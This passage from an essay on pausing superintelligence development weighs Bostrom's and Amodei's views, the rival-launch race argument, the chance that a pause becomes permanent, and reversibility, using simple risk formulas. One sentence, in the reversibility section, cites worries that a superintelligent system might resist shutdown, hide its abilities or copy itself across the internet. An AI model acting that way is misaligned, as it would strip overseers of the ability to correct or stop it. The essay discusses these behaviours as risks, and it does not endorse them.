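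Amodei accepts much of Bostrom's concern. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within a decade. He still concludes that companies should slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Politicians more often appeal to the fear that a rival will launch first. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins." It also reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook," and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

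People who make this argument are pessimistic about the world after a rival's success, and often about how soon it will come. They tend to be hopeful about the risk of their own launch. How much they should hurry depends on how bad the rival's success would be. Suppose that each side's launch would carry a 25% risk, that the rival has a 20% chance of launching in any year, and that the background hazard is small enough to ignore. If a success by the rival is worth a share s of a success at home, another year of waiting pays only if

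r > 0.6(1 − s)

If the rival's success is worth 90% as much, safety work has to lower the risk by more than 6% a year to justify waiting. That threshold rises to 30% if the rival's success is worth half as much, and to 60% if it is worth nothing.

When both governments reason this way, each one's haste confirms the other's fear. They resemble the two donors who each avoided the unknown urn and together saved fewer lives than they could have. Governments can also guard against a rival without speeding up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and protect models better against theft, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the US. Such measures lower the yearly chance that the rival launches first, but they might also make China less willing to cooperate.

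Bostrom also fears that a pause would never end, because it could be repeatedly extended or a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. He thinks the danger is greater if the pause comes from a popular movement that stigmatizes superintelligence itself, and greatest under a strict worldwide agreement, because no country could then continue development.

The fear that a pause would never end combines pessimism about politics, which the launch model leaves out, with optimism about the future that a permanent ban would prevent. In the standard example with u at 0, a ten-year pause raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 86%. That gain disappears if the chance that the pause never ends is above 7%. If the years before the launch count, and a successful launch is worth 1,000 years of present life, the pause is worthwhile as long as that chance is no higher than 19%, because a permanent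 ban still leaves people with the present world.

A higher transition risk justifies accepting a much greater chance that a pause becomes permanent. If a one-year pause would reduce the risk by as much as the AI Futures Project believes, it is worthwhile unless the chance that it never ends is above 58%. Someone who opposes a pause because it might become permanent must therefore either think the transition risk is moderate or have very little confidence that governments would end the pause.

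### Whether a delay is easier to undo

The most common argument for treating delay and speed differently is that a society that waits can always launch later but cannot undo a launch. Druzin and colleagues write that there may be only one chance to get superintelligence right, because a superintelligent system might resist being switched off, hide its abilities until it is too late, or copy itself across the internet. They think most other dangers leave more room to correct mistakes.

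Launching clearly commits humanity more than delaying for a single year does, but delay also has irreversible effects. People who die during the wait cannot be brought back, and an existential catastrophe would end the option to launch. If the background risk of such a catastrophe is 0.2% a year, the chance of losing that option is 0.2% over one year and 18% over a century. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63%. A short delay is almost completely reversible, but a long one may not be.

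A delay may also leave society in a different position from where it started. Better hardware could make progress sudden once the delay ends, and Bostrom warns that enforcing the delay might require a powerful system of control, which could push the future in a totalitarian direction.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. Suppose the transition risk is 75% and the public will accept only one year of pause. If safety work lowers the risk by a relative 5% a year while systems are weak, an early pause brings it to 71%. The AI Futures Project estimated 40% for a year's pause with far more capable systems. A planner who expects to get only one pause therefore has a strong reason to save it until systems are more capable, even if she is very worried about the launch.

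Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead. This pause is the easiest to reverse because it ends by itself, but it would be short. Governments could set an end date for a longer pause, though later governments could extend it.

The reversibility argument also gives no reason to stop waiting. A planner who compares an irreversible launch with one more year of nearly reversible delay will choose the delay, and she will face the same comparison a year later. To avoid waiting indefinitely, she has to compare how much each year of safety work lowers the transition risk with how much background hazard that year adds. Once the reduction no longer exceeds the added hazard, being able to launch later is no longer a reason to wait.
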